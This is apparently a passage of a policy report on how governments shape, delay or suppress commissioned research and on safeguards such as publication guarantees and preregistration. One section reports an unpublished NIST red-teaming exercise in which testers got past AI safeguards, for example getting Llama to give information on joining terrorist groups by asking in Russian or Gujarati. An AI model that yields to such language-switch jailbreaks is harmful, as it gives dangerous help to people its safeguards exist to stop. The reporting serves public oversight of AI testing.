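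The committee also describes two surveys by journalists. In Denmark, *Politiken* questioned 1,200 researchers who had worked for government. About 8% said their results had been altered in the final report, while 13% had seen a project's parameters distorted so that only politically desirable conclusions were possible. This fits the British finding that the design stage matters more than the draft. In the Netherlands, university staff told *NRC Handelsblad* about unwanted influence from government clients as often as from companies.

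### What officials changed and what they failed to change

The committee picked its four case files because interviewees had raised concerns about them. The files show how officials pressure researchers but provide little evidence of how often this happens.

The longest dispute was over an evaluation of a law on court fees. The WODC's researchers believed one aim of the law had been to discourage unnecessary appeals and wanted to examine whether it did. Officials insisted the legislators had set no such aim. The ministry was preparing to raise court fees again, and a critical report on fees as a deterrent could have reduced its support. In July 2013 an official wrote that the ministry would try to undermine the results on this point in its response to the report.

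The centre's managers sided with the ministry. In December 2013 the director and a counterpart at the Council for the Judiciary, which was helping with the study, ordered the researchers to drop the disputed aim. The researchers objected that this violated their scientific integrity, and the chair of the supervisory committee backed them. The report appeared in 2017 with the aim still in it, now described as an additional one, but the argument had taken up much of the researchers' time. The study also almost stopped for about a year because of private circumstances among many of those involved, staff reshuffles and temporary contracts that the centre did not renew. The committee took no view on who was right about the law.

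Officials had more success with a study of a law that made telecoms companies keep customers' data. They worried that some findings would lead to awkward discussions and wanted a picture that offered the minister "more perspective". The researchers refused. But after the supervisory committee had approved the report, the WODC's director sent them back for more fieldwork. The new fieldwork confirmed their earlier findings, but they still had to rewrite a critical chapter on the regulators. According to people involved, only an attentive reader could now find the chapter's message. The director framed his objections as methodological, and he may have sincerely thought the evidence was thin.

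In the other two studies, officials got less of what they wanted. A counter-terrorism official asked for four quotations to be reconsidered just before a report was published, and the director replied that the objection came too late. In a study of entry bans for migrants, officials asked for the names of key informants and the centre refused. But they got the study's scope widened after the plan was final, while also pressing for an early finish. A junior minister had promised parliament the results by the summer of 2014 without consulting the centre. The pressure ended when the government withdrew the bill it had wanted the study for.

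Promises of this kind resemble a law that orders a study by a fixed date. The committee warns that such promises can leave researchers with a task they consider impossible to do properly, especially if officials keep adding questions. The evaluation of the data law had a similar flaw. The ministry wanted to call the study an evaluation because it had promised parliament one, but investigators had been requesting such data for years before the law took effect, so there was no earlier period for comparison.

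Survey respondents also described officials who asked for last year's figures because this year's were worse, held back data until a study ran late, or briefed interviewees on what to say. Most of these efforts protected an existing policy, but in at least one case researchers received an urgent request to use a more serious scenario than they thought right, because the numbers would otherwise come out too low. An agency that had already decided to regulate chatbots might well make the same request.

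Staff thought the pressure came more from middle-ranking officials, some of them keen to please their superiors, than from the top of the ministry. The pressure also accumulated, and the committee heard of experienced researchers who eventually stopped resisting and of a few who went on sick leave. In the four files, pressure had little effect as long as the centre's managers supported their researchers. That support was uncertain because the director belonged to the management team of the ministry's most senior civil servant and saw him every week.

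### The line between question and method

Under Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's rule, ministry officials may propose a subject and discuss the research question, but the researchers decide on the method, analysis and conclusions. Influence becomes undue when an official puts so much pressure on researchers that political or other non-scientific interests guide their work.

Influence can improve a study, as when an official corrects a wrong date or points out a missing source. *Policy research under pressure* uses a scale by Pleger and Sager that runs from support and betterment to undermining and distortion.

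The survey included two invented cases, and respondents agreed more about the first than the second. In the first, an official tells researchers to change two of their four conclusions because they conflict with policy. In every group, 94% to 96% of respondents called this unwanted influence. In the second, before the study starts, an official tells researchers to drop two questions because they are politically sensitive. 65% of WODC staff objected to this, but 11% of ministry staff thought the request acceptable and 46% were unsure.

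The disagreement is awkward because the British figures suggest that governments influence research most when the questions are chosen. A rule that protected only the method and conclusions would not cover that stage. Hertogh's committee partly addresses this by also forbidding officials to shape a study's design towards a result they want. Under this rule, an agency could ask whether companion chatbots affect children's sleep, but could not insist that researchers look only at the first fortnight of use in order to miss slower effects.

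It is hard to prove why an official asked for something. Officials seldom state a political motive, and a politically motivated objection can still be methodologically sound. In the entry-ban study, officials complained that the evidence came from small and unrepresentative groups, and the supervisory committee agreed with some of their criticisms. One rough test is whether the officials would have complained about the same sample if they had liked the result. A written record of each request and the reasons given for it would at least let an outsider apply this test.

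### The reforms

The WODC already had safeguards before the scandal. A protocol from 2016 banned direct orders to change methods or findings, but officials hardly ever gave direct orders. Only about a quarter of WODC and ministry respondents had known the protocol well. The new rules are more specific:

- ministers have no say over how the centre carries out its research;
- ministry departments must give the centre the information it reasonably needs;
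- policy departments must commission outside scientific research through the centre;
- normally only one policy official may sit on a supervisory committee;
- officials may comment on a study in progress only through that committee;
- a report must come out within six weeks of the director's approval.

The centre also moved to a separate building, got a new director and joined the national body for research integrity.

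Paul 't Hart, whom the ministry appointed to monitor the changes, reported in his final assessment in September 2021 that he had found no new cases of improper influence (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek*, "Back to common sense and good conversation"). WODC staff felt that the rules supported them when officials put pressure on them. Of the 30 who answered a question about the centre's independence, 18 agreed that the reforms had strengthened it.

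't Hart's own survey gives some reason to doubt that the reforms solved the problem. One WODC employee reported that, since the reforms, there had been unwanted influence on a study during both the research and its publication. Nine of 28 staff said research was still at least sometimes vulnerable to influence, and the other 19 did not know. These numbers are small, and unlike Hertogh's committee, 't Hart did not check the correspondence on individual studies. The reforms probably helped, but the evidence is mostly that staff felt safer and that nobody had found another scandal.

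't Hart thought the ministry had introduced the formal rules quickly and then neglected the slower work of training new officials and discussing difficult cases. Opinions on individual rules differed as widely in 2021 as they had in early 2020. Some staff said policy departments were bypassing the WODC, for example by funding research through subsidies or using their own analysts. A great deal of the ministry's research had never gone through the WODC anyway, because the ministry's executive agencies were exempt. Officials who still wanted to lean on researchers could do so where the rules didn't apply.

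The new distance also caused problems. Some officials became so nervous that they hesitated to send an ordinary email about a study. The limit on committee members tended to exclude police and prosecutors, who often knew which records existed and whether researchers could use them. Several WODC researchers also disliked this, and set up separate advisory groups for the people they had to leave out, which meant holding the same discussions twice. The rules allowed an extra expert from the field in complex cases, but many people had not realised this.

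### The case for staying close

Those complaints support a serious argument against limiting contact between researchers and officials. Researchers who never talk to officials may answer a question that nobody needs answered, or plan a study around data that don't exist. When one WODC study of a counter-terrorism law began, officials knew far more about the subject than the researchers did. Ministry staff can also get confidential records more easily than outsiders can.

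A reader who commented on Page's summary argued more bluntly that some academics agree to a department's questions and then pursue their own interests, and that this is one reason so many reports go unread. Voters elect governments, not professors, to decide which problems matter. That is a good reason to let legislators and officials choose the subject of a mandated study, but not to let them pick the sample or rewrite the summary.

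Studies that politicians ask for aren't always useful either. Research that ministers had promised to parliament, or that members had asked about, took up about 15% of the WODC's budget in 2008 and almost 30% in 2017. 't Hart thought such research often did little to improve policy while taking up scarce capacity. He suggested that some of these studies mainly helped a minister get through a debate, and he advised both ministers and members to pause before asking for more.

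Some governments put a separate body between the agency and the researchers. This can preserve distance, but it risks depriving researchers of practical knowledge, such as what decision the agency has to make, when it has to make it and what records it holds. Even without a separate body, an agency could tell researchers these things directly, since they can't easily learn them elsewhere. It could then ask people with no stake in the decision to check, before work begins, that the specification allows for findings the agency would not like.

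## Who controls publication: delay, editing and suppression

A sponsor that fails to influence a study's design or its researchers can still decide who reads the study and when. A legislator who has to vote before the report comes out cannot use its findings, even if the data are good and the researchers are independent.

Control over release also lets a sponsor mislead people with studies that are individually sound. Suppose a chatbot is harmless, and an agency that wants to restrict it commissions five good studies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting harm. The chance that at least one reports harm is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), and the agency could publish that study and withhold the others. If the product were harmful, an agency that opposed regulation could publish only the studies that failed to detect the harm.

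The main remedy is a publication guarantee, a binding requirement to release the findings in full by a set date, whatever they are.

### Ways to hold back a study

Some contracts let the funder veto publication. Many Australian government agreements require researchers to get the funder's approval before they publish, as McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues note in *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021). A funder with this power can leave the request unanswered until the findings no longer matter, without ever refusing it.

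A sponsor without a veto can still delay a report by asking for another round of review. In *Missing Evidence*, an inquiry for the British charity Sense about Science, Sedley (2016) found that uncertainty about a report's format and how to review it could delay publication. Some witnesses suspected officials of exploiting this uncertainty. Researchers find it hard to object to another round because review often improves a report.

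Officials can also choose when a report comes out. The British prime minister's advisers manage announcements across government with a schedule called the Grid. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley's inquiry that no report could come out without a slot on it. According to Fox, one 200-page report on mental health was delayed because two of its pages linked depression to the recession, which clashed with a major speech on the economy. Officials could also use the Grid to release an awkward report on a day when journalists are busy with something else.

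A sponsor can publish the whole report on time and still leave the main finding out of its summary or press release. It may also have no duty to publish. If a law names only a legislative committee as the recipient, and no other rule requires publication, the committee's chair, who may also have written a bill on the subject, may decide whether outsiders ever see the report.

### How often funders try

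McCrabb and colleagues contacted the researchers behind 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They asked whether the funder had done any of seven things while the researchers were reporting that trial. Half replied, and 18 of the 98 who answered these questions (18%) reported at least one.

| What the funder did | Researchers reporting it |
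|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable | 9 |
| Asked for conclusions closer to its interests | 6 |
| Delayed the findings until a better time, such as after an election | 5 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 |
| Asked the team to leave out unfavourable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged the team from presenting results to interested groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that would suit it | 2 |

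The true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the authors who failed to reply had experienced any of this, to 59%, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, partly because they found the authors through published papers and so could not include trials whose results a funder had kept entirely unpublished. But because every trial in the survey had reached a journal, the survey measured attempts at suppression, many of which must have failed at least in part. The most common item, "reluctance", might also cover anything from a veto to an email expressing disappointment.

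Of the researchers funded by ministries, councils and other government bodies whose main job isn't research, 28% reported at least one attempt at interference, the highest share for any type of funder. The figure for government agencies that only fund research was 19%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody with purely industry or charity funding reported an attempt, but there were few such trials. Agencies that only fund research have less reason to care about the result, but the 19% figure suggests that giving the money to a research council may not solve the problem.

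Earlier surveys found similar percentages, though they asked about several years of work rather than a single trial. In 2006, 21% of Australian public health researchers said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. In a 2015 survey of Canadian federal scientists, 24% said that in the previous five years someone had asked them to exclude findings from a report.

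### Britain's missing research

Sedley, a former judge, tried to count unpublished studies directly but couldn't. The British government spends about £2.5 billion a year on research to guide policy. When his inquiry asked 24 departments what research they had carried out or commissioned, only four supplied full lists, and ten replied that finding out would cost too much. Some research had become what Sedley calls "ghost research", known only to the officials who ordered it and lost when they changed jobs.

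He found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely, and thought they probably published most outside studies without undue delay. But a department that doesn't know what it commissioned can't show that it published everything. He also found good evidence of politically convenient delays, including in research on food banks, sugar and alcohol prices. McCrabb and colleagues cite his account of the alcohol case, in which the Department of Health deliberately delayed key findings and Parliament made a critical decision on minimum pricing without them, just as it would have if the findings had been suppressed.

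Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, argues that Sedley's inquiry mainly revealed disorganisation. This fits most of the evidence, although poor records also make deliberate delay easier to hide. Sedley's first recommendation, a public register of all research that government commissions from outsiders, would help with both problems. If officials had to enter each study when they signed the contract, anyone could see which reports were overdue. Rutter also wants departments to learn from those that already do this well. The government's response was lukewarm. Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017) records a minister telling the House of Lords that departments could already publish research in one place, the GOV.UK website. Sedley's inquiry, however, had heard nothing positive about finding research there.

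### The red-teaming study that NIST did not publish

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a finished report that was never published. The report covered an exercise in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where testers tried to make several AI systems misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. The exercise was part of ARIA, a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars. The testers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. For instance, Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups if they asked in Russian or Gujarati.

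The organisers have confirmed much of the set-up in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an event run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence on 24–26 October 2024, in which two teams tested products from four companies. The testers, chosen from the top scorers in an earlier online contest, also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful as a guide to testing. The paper credits NIST with a part in the online contest but attributes the conference event to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". It gives few results, though the organisers say they presented the findings at the 2025 conference. Specialists may therefore have learned some of the findings a year late, but a conference presentation is no substitute for a public report.

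The evidence about motive is weaker. Several anonymous people familiar with the matter told *WIRED*, whose reporting The Decoder summarises, that the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. If the sources are right, officials may have held the report back before anyone in the new administration asked them to, so there might be no order for an investigator to find. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, which suggests that the agency was already cautious before the change of government.

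Other explanations are possible. The report described working attacks on named companies' products, and those companies may have objected. The testers also found some of the categories in NIST's risk list too vague to use, which would have embarrassed the agency under any president. General hostility to red teaming is less likely, since the administration's July 2025 AI plan called for this kind of testing, although it also called for NIST to drop terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance.

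NIST did not stop publishing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported on a separate pilot with seven applications from five organisations, and NIST added a planning manual in September 2026. But the pilot was much less sensitive. Its testers tried to get chatbots to reveal television plots, suggest unsuitable recipes or invent travel information. NIST (2025) explains in the test materials that the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. The sample results refer to the products only as Applications A, B and C. An agency that publishes its mild results and withholds its alarming ones misleads the public, whatever its reasons.

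### The Copyright Office's early release

The US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, published its report on training AI models with copyrighted works before the report was final. The report advises Congress on a legal question worth a great deal to AI companies, though it isn't a study of harms. It concluded that some training was likely to count as fair use, which needs no permission, and some was likely to require a licence.

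President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025. The next day Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, released the report in a "pre-publication version". On 10 May a White House official emailed Perlmutter that her job was over. These dates come from a court opinion that the government's lawyer, Sauer, appended to his *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025).

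The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) says it was released early in response to inquiries from Congress and interest from others, and that a final version would follow soon with no substantive changes expected. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* (2025), a law firm's note, calls the pre-publication format "highly unusual" and points out that the office had not used it for the report's first two parts. The timing was also odd, since the release came the day after Perlmutter's superior was dismissed. Perlmutter may have rushed the report out because she expected to lose her post, and the president may have dismissed her because of what it said, but neither is established.

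Perlmutter alleges that she lost her job over the report, and cites later statements by the president. The appeals court treated this as an allegation, writing of what would follow "if those facts are proven true". Hayden's dismissal shows that the White House was already replacing the Library's leaders before the report appeared, so Perlmutter might have been dismissed anyway. Sauer argues that the president has the power to remove such officials whatever his reasons, so the courts may never have to decide why he dismissed her.

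Perlmutter has kept her post for now. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that the appeals court restored her in September 2025 while her case continued, and that the Supreme Court declined to intervene on 30 June 2026, without deciding whether a president can remove officials at the Library. The final report had still not appeared when Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) discussed that order. Lawyers think courts would give a final version more weight, so the delay matters even though anyone can read the draft.

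The public has the Copyright Office's report because the person in charge of the work also had the authority to release it. Apparently nobody in charge of the red-teaming study both had that authority and was willing to use it. Congress may yet weaken the Copyright Office's independence. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would make its head a presidential appointee, Techdirt reported.

### What a publication guarantee needs

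A publication deadline is weak if an official can delay the event that starts it. The Dutch centre's six-week limit starts only when its director approves the report, and a director who dislikes a report can delay approval. It would be safer to count from the day the researchers deliver the report, or to put a calendar date in the law. With a calendar date, an agency could still start late and leave too little time for the work, so the law could also set a date for signing the contract.

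The contract must also set a consequence if the agency misses the deadline, and the best is probably to let the researchers publish the report themselves without permission. They should have this right from the start, and it should cover the data and methods as well as the conclusions. The agency should be able to comment on the report, but its approval should not be required. McCrabb and colleagues also want journals to make authors disclose their funding conditions, which would expose contracts that lack such a clause. However, researchers who hope for another contract may not use the right to publish. An automatic duty to post the report in a public archive would mean they don't have to choose. Studies by an agency's own staff need even more protection, because employees who publish against orders can lose their jobs.

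The legislature and the public should get the report on the same day. Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, told Sedley that it was often useful to release research together with the government's policy. She argued that criticism without an official response could damage confidence where public safety was at stake. That is a reasonable argument for giving an agency time to prepare a response, but it doesn't justify letting the agency decide how much time it needs.

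Official statistics offer a model. British statisticians announce release dates in advance, and the rules for most departments allow selected ministers and officials to see the figures no more than 24 hours early. The Office for National Statistics ended this early access for its own figures in 2017. A day is enough to prepare a response to an unemployment rate, but two or three weeks might be fair for a long study of children's mental health. Announcing the date before anyone knows the results matters more, because then nobody can move it without being noticed. The researchers should write the summary, and the agency can publish its objections alongside. Sedley recommends the same when officials doubt a study's quality, because publication lets other experts judge who is right.

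Some officials fear that compulsory publication would lead governments to commission less research on awkward subjects. The worry is realistic for studies that a minister can choose not to order. It applies less to mandated studies, which the agency has to carry out, although legislators who fear the findings could still choose not to require a study.

### Secrets worth keeping

A sensible guarantee would let an agency withhold some material. British principles on scientific advice, which Sedley quotes, allow exceptions for "over-riding reasons" such as national security or the risk of helping someone commit a crime. Governments that test AI models often rely on reasons like these. The exact wording that gets a model to help with a cyberattack can be dangerous to publish, at least until the company has fixed the fault. But the number of successful attacks, the products affected and the kind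 of harm are rarely dangerous to disclose, and press reports on the NIST study gave some of these details without instructions for carrying out the attacks. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it. An agency could withhold the sensitive passages for a similar period and publish the rest on time.

Privacy seldom justifies withholding a finding either. Researchers can report how often chatbots encouraged self-harm without publishing anyone's conversations. Small samples need more care, because an age, a town and a date may be enough to identify a teenager. Researchers may have to combine categories or leave out a case history.

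Trade secrets are the exception most open to abuse, because usually the company that wants a passage removed is the one that knows whether it is really secret. Details of how a model works may qualify, but how much time children spend on a product, or how they fare afterwards, should not. The data agreement should specify this before the company hands anything over.

A sponsor that wants something removed should have to identify the passage and give its reason in writing within a week or two of seeing the report. Somebody with no stake in the result should then decide whether to remove it. If the dispute is unresolved by the release date, the report should come out with that passage blacked out. The published version should mark each gap, give the reason for it and set a date for reviewing it, so readers can tell whether a prompt or a conclusion was removed.

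## Fixing the plan before the results: preregistration and registered reports

A study published in full and on time can still mislead readers if the researchers tried several analyses and kept the one that gave the answer they or their sponsor wanted. Preregistration and registered reports address this by having researchers commit to an analysis before anyone knows the results.

### Twenty chances to find harm

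Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a chatbot has no effect on teenagers, a study that tests one outcome, such as loneliness, still has a 5% chance of finding a significant effect, which would be a false positive. If the study tests k independent outcomes, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k.

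| Outcomes tested (k) | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

A study of children's mental health can easily have 20 measures. It might ask both the child and a parent about loneliness, sleep, anxiety, depression and attention, after one month and again after six. These measures overlap, since an anxious child often sleeps badly, so the true figure would be somewhat below 64%. But the researchers also decide whom to exclude, which age groups to compare and what to adjust for, and each decision gives them more results to choose from.

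About half of all false positives will suggest harm and the other half benefit. A researcher who hopes to find harm therefore has about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant harm among 20 independent outcomes (1 − 0.975^20), and a researcher who hopes to find a benefit has the same chance. A legislator who wants to ban the product and a company that sells it could each find a result to quote in the same data.

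The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%. However, a sponsor that would rather not find harm can exploit this correction too. Suppose the chatbot makes sleep worse, and a study with sleep as its only outcome would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the researchers add 19 other outcomes and correct for all 20, that chance falls to about 41%. The study looks more thorough, but it is more likely than not to miss the harm. This is why it matters that researchers name one main outcome, or a few, in advance.

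### What goes into a preregistration

A useful preregistration specifies:

- who can take part, how many people the researchers will recruit and when they will stop;
- the main outcome, how they will measure it and when;
- the comparison group;
- the rules for excluding people and handling missing answers;
- the statistical test, what it adjusts for and the threshold for significance;
- how large a difference would matter in practice.

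The researchers post the plan on a public site that records the date. Many use the Open Science Framework (OSF), while medical researchers often use ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry. Researchers can still change the plan, but the old version stays visible.

Some registries require much less. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, list what ClinicalTrials.gov requires, including a study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. This fixes what the researchers will measure but leaves them a lot of freedom in how they analyse it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, using almost 16,000 test results from experiments in economics. Registration alone made no significant difference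 to the signs that researchers had tried analyses until one gave the result they wanted. Registration with a full analysis plan did seem to reduce those signs. A law that only told an agency to "register" a study of AI harm could therefore result in registration without a full analysis plan.

Even a detailed plan exposes some kinds of influence better than others.

| Way to influence a study | What a detailed preregistration does about it |
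|---|---|
| Report a different main outcome | Exposes it, if someone compares the plan with the report |
| Stop recruiting when the result looks good | Exposes it, if the plan fixes the sample size |
| Drop participants who spoil the result | Exposes it, if the exclusion rules are exact |
| Withhold the whole report | Reveals that a study is missing, but not what it found |
| Choose a flattering comparison or a short follow-up | Puts the choice on record but does not prevent it |
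| Analyse the data first and register afterwards | Nothing, unless someone can prove when the researchers got the data |

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence for registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin's study of 55 large heart disease trials, which tested drugs and dietary supplements and were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research funder. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

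In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, but they could not present it as the main finding. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials (48–56%) could have reported a benefit, about the same rate as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say this does not prove that registration caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods they compared. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI, which has no product to sell and may therefore design harder tests, was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

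Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. Another possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is that the later trials measured different outcomes. In their tables, about half of the earlier trials but only four of the later 25 used outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to shift than deaths. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, roughly seven of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with only one of the 21 later ones. The change in outcomes therefore explains little of the fall.

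A more serious problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was on the registry at any time before publication. Of the 25 trials, 18 had started before the registry opened in 2000, so registration came too late to affect their design. It could still have stopped researchers from promoting a lucky secondary result, which is the effect Kaplan and Irvin propose. Their evidence fits that explanation well, but closer control by a public funder could account for much of what they found.

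### Plans that nobody checks

A public plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with what they publish. The COMPare project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for 67 trials from five leading medical journals over six weeks. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had specified and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, although all five had endorsed guidelines against unexplained changes.

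Some of the discrepancies were minor. Outcome switching is more serious, because researchers report a different main outcome from the one they planned to measure and don't say so. But researchers have little reason to fear being caught doing this if an editor won't print a correction about even a small discrepancy.

Psychologists have had similar trouble. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a journal's badge for preregistration. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every change, and nine disclosed none. The most common changes were to the planned sample size, exclusion rules or analysis. Many were probably sensible, since recruitment goes badly and equipment breaks, but readers can't judge changes they don't know about.

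This may help explain a disappointing result. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often and their effects were no smaller. If preregistration had stopped researchers from picking favourable analyses, both the share of positive results and the effect sizes should have been lower.

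An agency can do better than the journals because it writes the contract. It could require the researchers to attach a table listing each planned analysis, whether they ran it as planned, and the reason for any change. It could also pay someone outside the team to check that table against the original plan before the report comes out. For most studies, this would probably take a few days and cost very little compared with data collection.

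### Registering a slanted study

The main objection to preregistration is that a sponsor that controls a study's design can tilt it towards the result it wants from the start, without needing to change the analysis later. Drug companies have had to register their trials for years, and drug trials still tend to favour the company that pays for them.

Suppose an AI company registers a study of whether its companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Its researchers recruit 200 new users, exclude anyone who has been treated for depression, follow the rest for two weeks and count only a large rise in average loneliness as harm. They keep to the plan and report finding no harm. An agency that wants restrictions could register a study that recruits from a support group for people who say chatbots hurt them, and counts any upsetting conversation as harm. Both studies would pass a check of the report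 against the plan, and both sponsors could advertise their study as preregistered.

The evidence on drugs is a little more encouraging than the objection suggests. Many of the trials behind the Cochrane figures date from before registration was compulsory, and Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials shrank as registration requirements came in. Among the later heart trials, 23 of 25 had some funding or free drugs from a company, and nearly all of them still reported no benefit, but a public body usually helped design those trials. Registration seems to limit a sponsor's influence best when the sponsor pays for part of a study without controlling it.

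A registered plan also lets critics object to a two-week follow-up before they know the result, so nobody can accuse them of objecting because they dislike the findings. But nobody has to read the plan, and the researchers don't have to answer anyone who does. Registered reports were a response to this weakness.

### How a registered report works

A registered report goes through peer review twice, and the first and more important review comes before the researchers collect their data.

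1. The researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. They can insist on changes, such as a longer follow-up or a fairer comparison.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Journals call this in-principle acceptance.
4. The researchers register the accepted plan, collect the data and carry out the planned analysis.
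5. Reviewers compare the finished paper with the plan. They can reject it if the researchers broke the plan without good reason or drew conclusions that the data don't support, but not because the results are dull or unwelcome. The researchers can add other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

The first review could stop the company's two-week study, because a reviewer would ask why anyone expects loneliness to develop so quickly. The journal's promise to publish regardless of the findings also gives researchers much less reason to hunt for a significant result.

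Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by late 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Not all of that gap is due to the format. Researchers chose whether to write a registered report, and they may have used the format for ideas they doubted, because it guaranteed a paper even if the idea failed. Forty-one of the 71 were also replications, and people often repeat a study because they suspect it was wrong. But replication isn't the main explanation, since only half of the 30 registered reports with new hypotheses found support for them.

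The figure of 96% is also hard to believe on its own. Even on the generous assumptions that 90% of the hypotheses psychologists tested were true and that their studies detected true effects 80% of the time, only about 73% of papers would report support (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.73, with a 5% false-positive rate). Many failures must therefore be missing from the ordinary literature or appear in it as successes. Registered reports very likely reduce this problem, although the comparison can't show by how much.

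For studies of AI harm, fewer false positives would mean fewer false alarms as well as fewer exaggerated benefits. A registered report can still give false reassurance if the study is too small to detect a rare harm, and only reviewers who ask about sample size and follow-up will prevent that. An agency that adopts the format should tell its reviewers to check for weak designs as carefully as for flexible ones.

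### Australia's social media age limit

Australia's evaluation of its minimum age for social media is the closest thing so far to a mandated harm study with a public plan. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The law requires an independent review within two years of that date. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is gathering evidence for the review by surveying more than 4,000 children and their parents five times. It is also tracking some children's phones and linking some survey answers to school and health records.

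The regulator, eSafety, funds and leads the evaluation of a law that it also enforces, according to its methodology report, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). It argues that this lets it act quickly on the findings, and its researchers work in a separate division from the staff who apply the law. Still, eSafety has a clear interest in the results, because a finding that the law had failed would reflect badly on it.

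#### Was it registered?

The researchers published their plan later than they should have. In the Stanford Social Media Lab's *Academic Advisory Group Statement on the Social Media Minimum Age Act*, the academics advising on the study promised to preregister its design on OSF and keep the record up to date. eSafety's *SMMA Academic Advisory Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a draft existed on 11 December 2025, when the first survey was nearly finished, and was to be posted before the team received any data. At the next meeting, eSafety reported that the protocol had been posted on OSF in February 2026, after the first survey had closed. Neither set of minutes gives the date the team first received data from that survey.

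February was early enough for the study's main purpose, because the evaluation looks for changes after the law took effect and the first follow-up survey didn't begin until March. The risk is greater for any analysis of the first survey alone, such as whether heavy social media users were already less happy.

The protocol also leaves a lot open. The *BMJ Open* version, *Impact of the Social Media Minimum Age Act on Australian young people* (Stevic, 2026), names targeted maximum likelihood estimation as the primary method for estimating cause and effect. This method compares children who complied with the law with those who didn't, adjusting for measured differences between them. But for changes in children over time, the abstract lists several kinds of statistical model that "may be used". The team plans to settle such details in separate preregistrations. In February, the Stanford researchers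 listed five topics for these, including wellbeing, online harm and parent-child relations.

Separate plans make sense for a study this large, but they make the work harder to check. By July 2026, eSafety was linking to the fourth version of the protocol. The abstract of an earlier version, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, mentions diary studies, but the abstract in *BMJ Open* does not. Nothing suggests that anyone changed the plan to get a better result, but checking that would require a critic to compare the versions and match each published result to the right plan. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis either, because eSafety will not make the data public, even with names removed. eSafety has good privacy reasons for withholding data about children, but readers have to rely more on the plan as a result.

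#### A baseline that ran late

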